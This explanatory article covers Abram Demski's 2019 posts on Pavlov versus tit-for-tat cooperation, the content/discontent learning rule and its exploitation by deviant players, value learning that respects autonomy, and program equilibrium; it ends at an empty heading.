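# Abram Demski's 2019 posts on cooperation: "Pavlov Generalizes" and "Non-Consequentialist Cooperation?"

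## Tit-for-tat, Pavlov and the question behind the posts

In early 2019 Abram Demski, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend), published two short posts about cooperation on the forum LessWrong. *Non-Consequentialist Cooperation?*, posted on 11 January, is about how a machine might help a person. *Pavlov Generalizes*, posted on 20 February, is about how players in a repeated game might come to cooperate when none of them knows anything about the others. Both dates come from the listings on GreaterWrong (2019), a mirror of the forum. Demski calls the January post a "very rough intuition pump". In the February post, Demski calls the Pavlov side of the argument "very sketchy" and allows that the older approach may hold up better in the long run.

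Both approaches grew out of the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game for studying cooperation between self-interested players. Two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, a study of the learning rule on which Demski's February post relies, use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
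|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.8 |
| **Defect** | 0.8, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, earning 0.8 instead of 0.5 against a cooperator and 0.2 instead of 0 against a defector. If both players defect for this reason, each gets 0.2, when each would have gotten 0.5 if both had cooperated. There is no way around this in a single round. But if the same two people play repeatedly, they can base each move on what happened before, and cooperation can become worthwhile.

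The best-known rule for doing so is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. It did outstandingly well in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments between strategies for the repeated game, and biologists adopted it as their main model of reciprocal altruism. Pavlov, also known as win-stay/lose-shift, repeats its own previous move if that move went well and otherwise changes it. In this game, payoffs of 0.5 and 0.8 count as going well, and 0.2 and 0 count as going badly. Steven Kuhn, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describes the same rule as cooperating if both players made the same move last time and defecting otherwise.

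After cooperating, tit-for-tat and Pavlov players both cooperate again if the other player cooperated and defect if the other player defected. The two strategies differ only after a player's own defection. If the other player cooperated in that round, a tit-for-tat player goes back to cooperating, while a Pavlov player, having earned 0.8, keeps defecting. If both defected, a tit-for-tat player defects again, while a Pavlov player, having earned only 0.2, tries cooperating.

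### One mistake, and one player who never cooperates

Suppose two players have been cooperating and one defects by accident. In the table, C means cooperate, D means defect, and the player who defected by accident is listed first.

| Round | Two tit-for-tat players | Payoffs | Two Pavlov players | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the slip) | D, C | 0.8, 0 | D, C | 0.8, 0 |
| 2 | C, D | 0, 0.8 | D, D | 0.2, 0.2 |
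| 3 | D, C | 0.8, 0 | C, C | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 4 | C, D | 0, 0.8 | C, C | 0.5, 0.5 |

The tit-for-tat players start taking turns exploiting each other, because each copies the other's previous move. This continues until one of them slips again, and each averages 0.4 a round, down from 0.5. The second slip either restores mutual cooperation or leads to steady mutual defection, depending on who makes it. If both players slip with the same small probability, then over a long enough game they spend a quarter of the rounds in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half with one exploiting the other. Each then averages 0.375, the same as if both chose their moves by coin toss. Making slips rarer doesn't change this long-run average, because the players also wait longer for a slip that restores cooperation.

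When one of two Pavlov players defects by mistake, they return to cooperation after a single round of mutual defection. The player who slipped gets 0.8 and keeps defecting, while the victim gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 0.2 and switch back to cooperation. Over the two rounds, the player who slipped collects 1.0, the same as two rounds of cooperation would have brought. The victim collects only 0.2, so the whole loss falls on the victim.

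That arithmetic suggests a weakness in Pavlov, which becomes clear against a partner who always defects. Against tit-for-tat, this partner earns 0.8 in the first round and 0.2 in every later one, a total of 2.6 over ten rounds, where steady cooperation would have earned 5. A Pavlov player gets 0 for cooperating with the defector and shifts, then gets 0.2 for defecting and shifts back, so it cooperates every other round for as long as the game lasts. The defector alternates between 0.8 and 0.2 and earns 5 over ten rounds, the same as by cooperating, so it has no reason to change. The Pavlov player averages 0.1 per round, half of what it could guarantee by always defecting.

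The exact tie holds only when the lone defector's payoff and the mutual-defection payoff add up to twice the reward for cooperating, as 0.8 and 0.2 do here and as 5 and 1 do in the common version of the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If the lone defector's payoff is a little larger, constant defection against a Pavlov player earns more than cooperating. If it is smaller, constant defection earns less than cooperating, but the loss is much smaller than it is against tit-for-tat.

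### Simulated populations and Swiss students

Which of these weaknesses matters more depends on how often players make mistakes and on who else is playing. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, studied this with simulated evolution. They filled a population with a mixture of probabilistic strategies, which set a chance of cooperating instead of a fixed reply. Mutation introduced new strategies, and selection favoured those that earned more. Pavlov did well, which Nowak and Sigmund had not expected. They credit it with two advantages over tit-for-tat: it corrects occasional mistakes, as in the table above, and it exploits unconditional cooperators. A Pavlov player who defects by accident against someone who always cooperates earns 0.8 and goes on defecting.

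This second habit protects cooperation. In a population where everyone reciprocates, unconditional cooperators do well and can multiply. Once there are enough of them, constant defectors can exploit them and spread. Pavlov players keep the number of unconditional cooperators down, which stops defectors from spreading this way.

Constant defectors can still spread directly among Pavlov players, so Pavlov is not evolutionarily stable, as the biologist J. Flegr notes in *In the real world, where the players sometimes make mistakes*, a chapter of the textbook *Frozen Evolution*. With the payoffs used here, a lone defector among Pavlov players earns 0.5 a round, as much as everybody else, so selection does not remove it. Nowak and Sigmund claim only that Pavlov seems more robust than tit-for-tat, and their simulations support this for a world with mistakes and a changing mix of strategies.

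By the time Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski tested people three years later, theorists had found that Pavlov wins only when both players move at once. When players take turns as donor and recipient, simulations favoured generous tit-for-tat, which reciprocates but forgives some defections at random. (By the formula in Kuhn's table, a generous player facing the payoffs above would forgive four defections in ten. A constant defector would then average 0.44, still less than it would get by cooperating.) Wedekind and Milinski (1996), in *Human cooperation in the simultaneous and the alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, had their subjects play both versions. According to Frozen Evolution, the subjects were 58 first-year biology students at the University of Bern who played for money and did not know the theory.

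Students mostly cooperated in both games. About 70% played in a Pavlovian way and 30% in a way resembling generous tit-for-tat, and they kept to their strategy from one game to the other even where the other strategy earned more. The difference was clear after a student had defected against a cooperator. One group nearly always returned to cooperation in the next round, and a group about twice as large nearly always defected again. As the theory predicted, the Pavlovian players seemed to do better when both players moved at once, and the generous ones earned more when players took turns.

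The 70% is weaker support for Pavlov than it looks, because the Pavlovian players did not follow the rule exactly. Wedekind and Milinski found that they lost less to defectors than strict Pavlov would have, and exploited cooperators more readily. They drew on several past rounds, whereas Pavlov as defined uses only one. Most of the students partly corrected Pavlov's worst fault, its vulnerability to defectors, by paying attention to who they were playing with.

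### What tit-for-tat requires

Demski came to this subject through Sarah Constantin's blog post *The Pavlov Strategy*, which GreaterWrong dates to 20 December 2018. Constantin wrote it after playing with the evolution simulator in an online game, *The Evolution of Trust*, where Pavlov, a strategy she did not know, beat tit-for-tat. In her runs, tit-for-tat needed a large head start in numbers to beat Pavlov, even when she added some cooperators or defectors. Tit-for-tat came out ahead without one only when constant defectors made up a large majority.

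Two of Constantin's points need correcting. She writes that after one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players end up in permanent mutual defection. Under the tit-for-tat rule, they would instead take turns defecting, and it would take a second mistake to produce mutual defection. She also mentions that an adapted version of Pavlov won a 2005 rerun of Axelrod's tournament, but that version kept little of Pavlov. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it played tit-for-tat for six rounds, sorted the opponent into one of five categories, and then played the optimal strategy against that category.

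Much of Demski's thinking about decision theory had assumed that tit-for-tat was in some sense the correct way to behave, and that the remaining job was to extend it beyond the prisoner's dilemma. In *Pavlov Generalizes*, Demski writes that these intuitions had formed without any knowledge of Pavlov and so deserved another look. In more complex games, a tit-for-tat player who wants to return cooperation for cooperation has to know what cooperation is in the game at hand. The player must understand the rules of the whole game as well as the payoff of the last round, distinguish the other agents from the rest of the environment, infer what they value, settle on norms that everyone could share, and work out whether the others have kept to them. Demski thinks several of these steps are hard to carry out and hard even to define. A Pavlov player, by contrast, only has to see whether things are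 going well or badly for itself.

Shah and Marden's example of a wind farm, which they use for a different purpose, illustrates the difference. Each turbine slows the wind for those behind it, so a turbine's output depends on how much energy the others extract, and engineers have no accurate model of this effect. To program the turbines to play tit-for-tat, someone would have to decide how much extraction counts as defection for each position and each kind of weather. When a turbine's output fell, it would have to determine whether the wind had dropped or a neighbour had extracted too much, and which neighbour. If the turbines had different owners, it would also matter what each owner wanted. A Pavlov-style turbine only has to read its own output and either keep its setting or change it.

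Pavlov lacks this advantage in the prisoner's dilemma itself. The four possible payoffs are all different, so a player who sees only its own payoff can tell what the other player did, and can follow tit-for-tat just as easily as Pavlov. If anything, Pavlov is more demanding there, because a player has to remember its own last move as well as the result. Constantin cites evidence that people lean towards generous tit-for-tat and away from Pavlov when they have to do a memory task at the same time. Demski's case therefore depends entirely on what happens in other games.

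Pavlov is also underspecified in other games, because it needs a way to tell which payoffs are good. This is obvious in the prisoner's dilemma, but a wind turbine's output reading doesn't show whether that output is good enough. To address this, Demski uses a learning rule by Jason Marden, Peyton Young and Lucy Pao, in which content players repeat their last action and discontent players act at random. He describes the resulting coordination as "surprisingly strong, but not actually very good".

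A commenter under the post added that Pavlov can be seen as an extremely shortsighted form of the law of effect, the principle that one repeats what has worked before. This principle applies in many settings and underlies much of reinforcement learning (training a program by reward). Someone replied that reinforcement learning does not reproduce Pavlov in the prisoner's dilemma without additions. The payoffs support this reply. A program that keeps a running average of each move's score will tend to settle on defection, because defection scores higher against either move by the other player, whereas a Pavlov player who has just scored 0.2 from mutual defection goes back to cooperating.

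### The question in the January post

*Non-Consequentialist Cooperation?*, from January, is about a different relation, in which one party helps the other. Demski does not connect the two posts. The January post starts from value learning, which means building an AI that works out what people value and then optimises for it. If this is what being helpful means, the best helper is the one that knows a person's values most completely and pursues them most effectively.

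People who help each other often hold back from doing whatever they think would be best for the other person. Someone may be fairly sure that a friend would be happier in another city and still think it isn't their place to make the move happen, though they might raise the subject or offer to lend a van. Demski takes this restraint to be part of helping, and calls this kind of help non-consequentialist because the standard for an action is whether it respects the person's autonomy, not how good its outcome is. The question for value learning is whether we could build a machine that helps in this way, such as a robot that acts only with a person's informed consent, and whether it would be any easier to build safely than one that optimises for what the person values.

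## How generalised Pavlov finds the best joint outcome

Demski adopts a learning rule in which players are more likely to settle for higher payoffs, with no fixed line between good and bad ones. Marden, Young and Pao designed the rule for systems such as wind farms (*Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, 2011; journal version by Marden, Pao and Young, 2014).

### The rule

The content/discontent rule is completely uncoupled, which means that a player uses only its own past actions and payoffs. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Each player remembers a benchmark action, a benchmark payoff and a mood, which is either content or discontent. A small number ε, the experimentation rate, controls how willing players are to change and to settle. Each round goes as follows:

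1. A content player repeats its benchmark action, except that with probability ε^c it experiments by picking one of its other actions at random. The constant c is at least n, the number of players.
2. A discontent player picks any of its actions with equal probability.
3. A content player whose action and payoff both match its benchmark stays as it is. Everyone else takes this round's action and payoff as the new benchmark and draws a new mood. The player becomes content with probability ε^(1−u), where u is the payoff it has just received, and otherwise becomes discontent.

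(The 2011 paper asks for c to be greater than n but uses c = n = 2 in its examples, and Shah and Marden allow c = n.)

With the four payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, the chance of becoming content in step 3 is:

| Payoff just received | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25% | 6.3% |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.4% | 0.0016% |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

A smaller ε makes players less likely to settle, especially when the payoff is low. Between the two columns, the chance of settling for 0.8 falls by a factor of four, and the chance of settling for 0 falls by a factor of a thousand.

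A rise in payoff also counts as a surprise. At ε = 0.001, a content player whose payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.5 becomes discontent 97% of the time. Taupin, Leturc and Le Martret (2025) call this behaviour unintuitive in *Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games*, and their version of the rule removes it.

Demski's summary in *Pavlov Generalizes* is looser than the original rule in two places. His content players have no benchmark and compare the payoffs of the last two rounds. This is nearly equivalent, because the benchmark is always what happened in the previous round. The exception is a player who experiments and happens to earn exactly the same payoff, who would still draw a new mood under the original rule. Demski also has content players experiment at the exploration rate itself, which suggests a probability of ε where the original rule has ε^c, and this difference matters.

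### Why the highest total wins

A state is stochastically stable if it keeps a positive share of the time in the long run as ε shrinks to zero. Marden and colleagues prove that if everyone follows the rule, and the game meets a condition discussed below, the stochastically stable states are exactly those where all players are content, their benchmark actions produce their benchmark payoffs, and welfare (the sum of all players' payoffs in a round) is as high as the game allows. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means mutual cooperation. Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium (a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own action), because each player could gain by defecting. Earlier completely uncoupled rules led players to the best Nash equilibrium, which in this game is mutual defection.

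The players end up maximising welfare, although none of them knows what it is. This happens because their chances of becoming content multiply. Suppose that both players are discontent and ε is 0.001. If both cooperate, each becomes content with probability 3.2%, so both do with probability 0.1%. If only one defects, the defector becomes content with probability 25% but the cooperator with probability only 0.1%, so both do with probability 0.025%. If both defect, the probability that both become content is 0.0016%. In general, all n players become content in the same round with probability ε^(n−W), where W is welfare. This is the product of their separate probabilities, and multiplying powers of ε adds their exponents, which adds up the payoffs.

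Content players experiment equally often whatever they earn, so how long a state lasts once everyone is content doesn't depend on its payoffs. The share of time players spend in each such state therefore depends on how often they enter it, and they enter the one with the highest welfare most often. They are four times as likely to settle on mutual cooperation as on one particular player exploiting the other when ε = 0.001, and sixteen times as likely when ε = 0.000001.

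The proof turns this into a count of powers of ε. When ε is tiny, the only situations that last are those in which everyone is content with an accurate benchmark, and the one in which everyone is discontent. Breaking up a settled state takes one experiment, which counts as c powers of ε. Moving from general discontent to a settled state counts as n − W. Each situation's total is the smallest number of powers needed for a set of steps that leads to it from all the others. The situation with the lowest total is the stochastically stable one.

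In the prisoner's dilemma with c = 2, there are four settled states. For the players to end up in mutual cooperation, the other three states must break up, which adds 2 each, and discontent players must settle on cooperating, which adds 2 − 1 = 1. The total is 7. The last step adds 1.2 for one-sided defection and 1.6 for mutual defection, so their totals are 7.2 and 7.6. For general discontent, all four settled states must break up, which gives a total of 8. Mutual cooperation is selected because it has the lowest total.

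The same count shows why content players must experiment so rarely. If they experimented with probability ε, breaking up a settled state would add 1 to the count instead of 2, and mutual cooperation and general discontent would tie at 4. The share of time the players spend choosing at random would then not shrink to zero as ε does. With more players, general discontent would usually win outright.

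### Players who cannot be disturbed

One experiment can break up a settled state only if discontent spreads from player to player. Marden and colleagues guarantee this with a condition called interdependence. Take any combination of actions and any group that leaves out at least one player. The group must have some way of changing its actions that alters the payoff of someone outside it. The prisoner's dilemma satisfies this, since each player's move always affects what the other earns. The following game does not:

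| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 |
| **Row plays B** | 0.25, 0 | 0.25, 0.75 |

Welfare is highest, at 1, when both play B. But the row player earns 0.5 from A and 0.25 from B whatever the column player does. The row player can therefore settle on A, and random play by an unhappy column player will not change that. The column player then does best with A too, so welfare ends up at 0.75. If instead a game splits into two parts that do not affect each other, each part reaches its own best outcome, and so does the whole.

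The wind farm seems to have the same problem as the game in the table, at least under the fixed wind conditions that Marden and colleagues assume. If the turbines at the back do not affect those at the front, the front turbines are in the row player's position and would settle on whatever maximises their own output, even though this reduces the farm's total output. The theorem would then not apply to the wind farm, the example that motivated it.

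### How long it takes

Demski considers the convergence very poor. All the players have to become content at almost the same moment, so they keep switching actions for a long time until this happens by coincidence, and then stay put for a very long time. In a rough calculation for the prisoner's dilemma, ignoring constant factors, each of the two states of one-sided defection takes up ε^0.2 times as many rounds as mutual cooperation, and mutual defection takes up ε^0.6 times as many. Mutual cooperation therefore takes up about 1/(1 + 2ε^0.2 + ε^0.6) of all rounds. With c = 2, each player experiments with probability ε², so a settled state lasts about 1/(2ε²) rounds.

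| ε | Share of rounds in mutual cooperation | Average payoff per player | Length of a settled state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 54% | 0.45 | 5,000 rounds |
| 0.001 | 66% | 0.46 | 500,000 rounds |
| 0.000001 | 89% | 0.49 | 5 × 10^11 rounds |

These are averages over a game long enough for the players to settle many times. In a shorter game, the result depends on where they settle first. At ε = 0.001, two discontent players need about a thousand rounds to settle. About one time in three, they settle on one player exploiting the other, and the victim then remains content while earning nothing for half a million rounds.

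The rule performs much worse with more players, because c has to grow with their number. Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2025), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-bit Feedback*, ran the rule on a game with ten players, two actions each and random payoffs. They tried values of ε from 0.00001 to 0.5 and ran the game for ten billion rounds. Even with the best ε, the players spent almost no time at the best outcome, and average welfare was about 11% below the maximum.

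The arithmetic above shows why no value of ε worked. With c = 10 and ε = 0.1, a settled state lasts about a billion rounds, so ten billion rounds allow only about ten attempts at finding the best of 1,024 combinations. At ε = 0.3, a settled state lasts about 17,000 rounds, allowing hundreds of thousands of attempts. But players are then only 13% more likely to settle on a combination than on one worth 0.1 less, which isn't enough to single out the best among so many.

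Still, 11% below the maximum is not a bad result. If the payoffs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, choosing at random would fall short by about a third. The players found good outcomes but not the best one, which fits Demski's advice. He thinks it makes no sense to set ε as low as the theorem requires, and would choose a moderate value and accept that players sometimes settle on something worse. The prisoner's dilemma figures support this, since lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.000001 raises the average payoff by less than a tenth but makes a bad settlement last a hundred million times as long.

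### Telling players what to expect

Demski traces the slowness to the lack of a fixed line between good and bad payoffs. Players don't know what they can reasonably expect, so they have to turn down almost everything. Designers who do know can program the players to become content once a payoff reaches a preset target.

With a target of 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, this produces something close to Pavlov. After an accidental defection, the player who slipped earns 0.8 and repeats the defection, while the victim starts playing at random. Sooner or later both defect and become discontent, and they eventually reach mutual cooperation and stay there. This takes ten rounds on average. Strict Pavlov players need only two, because they always switch instead of choosing at random, but ten is still far fewer than 500,000.

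In a symmetric game like this one, the target is obvious. For other games, Demski suggests basing it on a notion of fairness such as the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what each would get without an agreement. But calculating this requires knowing what every player stands to gain, and Pavlov's main advantage over tit-for-tat was that it didn't need this information. Preset targets can also make players easier to exploit if those players work out for themselves what is achievable.

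### Noisy payoffs

The rule also requires payoffs that repeat exactly. A content player treats any change as a surprise, so in a wind farm, where output varies with every gust, hardly any players would stay content two rounds in a row. Demski notes that players could average their payoffs over batches of rounds, but he considers this a hack and would prefer something more natural.

*Distributed Learning in the Presence of Disturbances* (Ramesh, Schmitt and Lygeros, 2018) described an alternative without batches before Demski's posts. A content player ignores any change in payoff smaller than a tolerance ρ, the largest change that noise alone can cause. The proof assumes that the noise takes a finite number of values and is independent from round to round. It also needs a stronger form of interdependence, because players must be able to shift one another's payoffs by more than ρ. The method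 also requires someone to know ρ in advance.

The players then maximise welfare under the most favourable noise rather than average welfare. Suppose one combination of actions always yields a welfare of 1, while another yields 1.1 half the time and 0.7 the other half. The second averages only 0.9, but the players will favour it because they tend to become content in rounds that yield 1.1 and then tolerate rounds that yield 0.7.

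Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on a small two-player game for a million rounds, starting ε at 0.1 and lowering it by 0.005% each round. In a typical run, the best pair of actions was the benchmark about 97% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because ε had fallen to 0.001 by round 92,000, and the chance of any further experiment in the rest of the run was about 2%. For most of the million rounds, the players were stuck wherever they had ended up by then. They had ended up at the best pair, but one run is little evidence of how often that happens.

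A more realistic simulation used ten slip roads on a motorway in Grenoble, with real traffic data from five weekdays. Each slip road could control traffic locally or coordinate with the next one downstream. The simulation went through 36 combinations of these choices and spent 890 of its 1,000 rounds in one of them. Travel time was 31% lower than without coordination. The slip roads broadcast their moods to one another, which removes the need for interdependence. Ramesh and colleagues chose ρ to make the slip roads settle quickly, which gave up the theorem's guarantee.

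The scale of the payoffs probably helped as well. In the final combination, the ten players' payoffs added up to 9.6 out of a possible 10. At the ε used, players with those payoffs all become content in about one round out of forty. If the payoffs had averaged 0.5, the chance would have been one in 10^20 per round. A designer who can scale payoffs so that good outcomes come close to 1 is in effect telling the players what payoffs to expect.

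Taupin and colleagues use the approach that Demski calls a hack and work out what it requires. Players hold their actions fixed for a block of rounds, average their payoffs, sort the averages into bins and ignore small shifts between bins. With bins 0.1 wide and ε = 0.001, the general guarantee needs blocks of about 350 rounds, so the process takes about 350 times as long. They prove this guarantee for a related rule, which suits Demski's purpose poorly because it favours Nash equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, with fine enough bins, players using this rule would end up in mutual defection.

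### Attempts to speed it up

Taupin and colleagues also improve the content/discontent rule. In their version, a player whose experiment doesn't raise its payoff returns to its old benchmark instead of becoming discontent, and a player whose payoff rises because of what others did accepts the improvement at once. A player earning the maximum payoff of 1 stops experimenting. If some outcome gives everybody 1, the players are certain to reach it eventually and never leave. Otherwise they favour the highest welfare, as under the original rule.

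Players can also start with a large ε, so that they explore quickly, and reduce it over time. Menon and Baras (2013) found conditions under which the probability of being at the best outcome then approaches 1. According to Taupin and colleagues, ε must not fall faster than some power of the number of rounds, and even on the best schedule, the probability of not being at the best outcome also shrinks only as a power of that number. They acknowledge that this is not very fast in practice. Reducing ε exponentially, as in the two-player test above, may work better, but it comes with no guarantee.

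Kiremitci and colleagues get a much larger gain by letting the players communicate a little. Everyone chooses actions at random for a fixed number of rounds. After each round, every player broadcasts a 1 with probability ε^(1−u), to signal that it would be content, and a 0 otherwise. Each player counts how often it played each action in rounds where everybody sent a 1. Once the random rounds end, it always plays the action with the highest count. The chance of a unanimous round is ε^(n−W), as before, but players can now compare outcomes by counting and don't have to wait through a series of settled states. In the prisoner's dilemma with ε = 0.1, about 3,000 rounds of exploration would almost always lead both players to cooperate.

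The formal guarantee requires a much smaller ε, much longer exploration and a single best outcome. Under those conditions, the total welfare lost grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, and the game need not be interdependent. But the players are no longer completely uncoupled, since each must hear from all the others. Once they finish exploring, they repeat the same action for ever, so they no longer shift when they lose.

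## Exploitation, and the comparison with tit-for-tat

So far, all players have followed the content/discontent rule. In *Pavlov Generalizes*, Demski worries about "bullies" who don't. If a player tries to work out what payoff it can reasonably expect, a bully can make high payoffs seem impossible until the player is content with low ones. A high ε causes a similar problem, because a player who settles easily will also settle for a bad offer. At a moderate ε, a bully has to be very patient, and other players have a reason to offer good terms, since the player is more likely to settle for them. At a very low ε, the player hardly ever settles, so the others gain nothing by pleasing it and do whatever gives them the highest payoff against random play.

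The prisoner's dilemma bears this out. Suppose one player follows the rule and the other always defects. By a rough calculation, the defector's long-run average compares as follows with what it would get by following the rule too:

| ε | Always defecting | Following the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| 0.000001 | 0.24 | 0.49 |

At ε = 0.1, a player gains by always defecting. Its rule-following opponent is nearly as likely to settle on cooperating, which earns 0, as on defecting, which earns 0.2, so it cooperates for more than a third of the game. At lower values of ε, the opponent mostly settles on defecting, and the defector loses by not cooperating. But at ε = 0.000001, the opponent needs about 120,000 rounds to settle. Until then it plays at random, which earns the defector 0.5 a round, as much as mutual cooperation would. In a much shorter game, the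 defector has no reason to cooperate.

### What one deviant can do

In October 2026, Shah and Marden published results on what happens when one player, the deviant, doesn't follow the rule and everyone else does. The first deviants they study either repeat one action forever or choose at random, like faulty equipment, rather than trying to exploit the others.

If the deviant always cooperates, the other player can earn 0.5 by cooperating or 0.8 by defecting, and in the long run it defects. Welfare is then 0.8 instead of the best possible 1, even though the deviant cooperates.

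With three players, a deviant who repeats one action can also stop the other two from influencing each other. In one of Shah and Marden's examples, the first player then earns 0 from action A and 0.1 from action B whatever the second player does. The first player therefore settles on B, which cuts the second player's payoff from 0.9 to 0.1 and welfare from 1 to 0.2. No completely uncoupled rule can avoid this in every game. B would be the right choice if A gave the second player 0 instead of 0.9, but the first player sees the same payoffs in both cases.

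A player who breaks the rule by playing at random keeps everyone else discontent, so the players try all combinations of actions equally often. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player then averages 0.375, although the rule-following player could average 0.5 by always defecting. Averaging payoffs over batches of rounds would help, because the rule-following player could then see that defecting earns twice as much as cooperating.

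Other deviants pursue their own interests. Shah and Marden use a version of the rule in which a player becomes content with probability ε^(b(1−u)). The parameter b, between 0 and 1, sets how hard the player is to please, and the original rule has b = 1. If everyone uses the same b, the players still end up maximising welfare. A deviant who doubles its own b counts double in the sum that they maximise. If the other player uses b = 1/2 and the deviant uses b = 1, mutual cooperation scores 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5, while the deviant exploiting the other player scores 0 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The players therefore end up with the exploitative outcome, in which the deviant gets 0.8 and the other player gets nothing.

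This works even when ε isn't tiny. At ε = 0.001, the deviant would average roughly 0.65 and the other player little more than 0.2, whereas both would get about 0.43 if neither deviated. Shah and Marden point out that the trick fails against a player who already uses b = 1, because the deviant cannot go higher. But that player cannot enforce the limit, and a deviant who broke it by using b = 2 would win by the same 1.6 to 1.5.

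They also construct a rule for deviants that works within their limits. A deviant using it never experiments while content, but sometimes becomes discontent for no outside reason, more often when its payoff is low. With the settings in their example and ε = 0.001, it would abandon mutual cooperation after about five rounds but keep exploiting the other player for about 24,000. When a deviant uses this rule in any interdependent game, the only stochastically stable outcomes are those that give the deviant its highest possible payoff.

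### Why a better rule would not help

Shah and Marden prove that every completely uncoupled rule that maximises welfare in all interdependent games gives some player in some game a reason to deviate. The argument is short. The deviant follows the rule exactly, except that it replaces each payoff it receives with a distorted number:

| Outcome | Real payoffs (deviant first) | Real total | Deviant's distorted payoff | Total after distortion |
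|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Deviant defects alone | 0.8, 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Other player defects alone | 0, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Both defect | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The rule uses only each player's own actions and payoffs, so play unfolds exactly as it would among honest players in a game where the distorted payoffs were real. The rule must lead players to the highest total in that game too, which is now 0.90, so the deviant gets to defect alone and earns a real payoff of 0.8.

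If both players exaggerate their payoffs in this way, the two one-sided outcomes tie for the highest total. Under the content/discontent rule, the players would then split their time between those outcomes and average 0.4 each. Deciding whether to exaggerate is therefore another prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 0.5 if both are honest and 0.4 if both exaggerate, while a lone exaggerator gets 0.8.

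These are all long-run results as ε shrinks to zero, so they assume very patient players. Changing b does not shorten the settled states, so a deviant who starts in a bad one may never receive the long-run gain.

Tit-for-tat is consistent with the theorem, even though it is completely uncoupled in the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperates with itself, and a patient player can't gain by deviating from it. The theorem is about a single rule that has to find the best outcome in every interdependent game without knowing which one it is playing. Whoever programs tit-for-tat has to know the payoff table, and tit-for-tat is no guide to playing other games. Pavlov appealed to Demski mainly because it needs so little knowledge, but that also makes it exploitable.

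### Two families of strategy

Demski treats tit-for-tat and Pavlov as members of two wider families. Strategies in the tit-for-tat family have rules. They reward cooperation with cooperation and punish defection in proportion. They do best when there are many of them and many less cooperative players, whom they can punish effectively as a group. Members of the Pavlov family have no rules and no idea of good or evil. They stay when things go well and leave when they don't. Others can influence them mainly through rewards, because punishment only makes them act at random, which is rarely what the punisher wanted.

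Random play is a weak deterrent, since a constant defector gets 0.5 a round against it but only 0.2 against tit-for-tat. Pressure can also work on a Pavlov-style player after all. Shah and Marden designed a deviant player that refuses to stay with any outcome but its favourite, and eventually the other player accepts getting nothing.

Demski's main objection to the tit-for-tat family involves a rock with "I cooperate" engraved on it. A tit-for-tat player would cooperate with the rock for ever and earn 0.5 a round when it could have 0.8. It makes no sense to cooperate with something that isn't an agent, so tit-for-tat needs some way of telling agents from objects. A content/discontent player doesn't. It will try defecting at some point, earn 0.8 and usually stay there. (Strict Pavlov is less reliable. If it starts by cooperating with the rock, it earns 0.5, counts that as a success and never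 finds out what defecting would bring unless it slips.)

Demski considers this a virtue, but Shah and Marden count the same behaviour as a loss of welfare when the partner always cooperates. They differ over whether the partner's payoff matters. A rock that gets 0 isn't harmed, but a turbine stuck at one setting still contributes to the farm's output, and a person who always cooperates is a victim. A player who sees only its own payoff can't tell these cases apart. Demski accepts that Pavlov players tend to exploit naive cooperators until none are left.

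### Predicting instead of remembering

Demski also considers agents that meet only once and predict each other's choice. The natural counterpart of tit-for-tat here is an agent he calls NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its estimate of the other agent's probability of cooperating. Without the small extra amount, two such agents could each correctly expect the other to cooperate 30% of the time and do the same. With it, each would have to cooperate more often than the other until both reached the maximum of 100%, but NicerBot also cooperates with the rock.

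If the agents are programs that can read each other's code, each can search for a proof that the other will cooperate, cooperate if it finds one, and defect otherwise. Barasz and others showed in a 2014 paper on robust cooperation that two such programs don't get stuck waiting for each other, even though each one's decision depends on a conclusion about the other. The researcher Caspar Oesterheld, who works on games between such programs, discussed the idea with Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026).

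The Löbian handshake rests on Löb's theorem: if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. Take the statement that both programs cooperate. If it were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. This follows from the programs' code, so the system can prove it, and by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. The programs find that proof and cooperate. The handshake doesn't depend on identical code, and Andrew Critch later showed that it works when the programs search only proofs up to a certain length, which can differ between them.

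Demski writes that agents using the handshake naturally defect against the rock. This is true of programs that look for the action with the best provable payoff, and of PrudentBot, which also checks how its opponent would treat a program that always defects. But the simple program just described can easily prove that the rock will cooperate, so it cooperates too. Oesterheld finds PrudentBot's check hacky. He also gives a reason for not defecting too readily. Someone might choose at random between submitting a program that always cooperates and one that cooperates only with those who cooperate with the first. Anyone who exploits the first program then loses the cooperation of the second.

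### Agent Simulates Predictor

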